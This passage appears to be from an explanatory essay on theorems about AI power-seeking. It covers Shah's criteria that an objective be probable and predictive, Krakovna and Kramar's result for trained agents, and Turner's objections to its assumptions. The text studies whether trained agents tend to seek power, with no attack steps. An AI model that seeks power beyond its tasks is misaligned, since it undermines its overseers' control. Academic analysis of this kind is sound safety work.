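Rohin Shah, a co-author of the first paper, has focused on what people mean when they say an AI system has an objective. In 2023 he proposed that a definition of "objective" should be probable and predictive. Krakovna and Kramar, who took the title of their paper from this proposal, apply the terms to power-seeking. It is probable if it is likely to arise in trained agents, and predictive if it lets us predict undesirable behaviour in new situations.

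A definition of an objective can easily meet one of these conditions, but meeting both is hard. If an objective is any reward function that makes a system's past behaviour optimal, every system has one, but knowing it doesn't help predict what the system will do next. If an objective is an explicit quantity that the system searches for ways to maximise, knowing it would help a good deal with prediction, but trained networks may not contain one. Turner's suggestion about values inside a planning agent has the same problem, though it would make the theorems more useful for prediction if such agents turned out to be common.

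A comment in the discussion of Shah's criteria points out that when someone says Alice is trying to advance her career, listeners understand without being told that she doesn't ignore everything else. Even a definition of goals that worked well for people might not carry over to AI systems. Language models that seem to have human goals may lack the limits that people take for granted in Alice.

Krakovna and Kramar accept Turner's point that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward, and cite his 2022 essay for it. They try to show with their theorem about trained agents that the power-seeking results can still hold if he is right. They end by asking for work that relaxes their assumptions and investigates how likely these are to hold. The assumptions include nonnegative rewards, a high discount rate and a finite number of states and actions.

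The assumption of finitely many states and actions looks the least troublesome, because Turner and Tadepalli's results don't need a finite number of options. The assumption that goals are chosen at random is much more serious, because Turner's later objection to counting applies to it. Krakovna herself examined the assumption of a complete break with the training situations in her 2024 paper with Gunter and Liokumovich.
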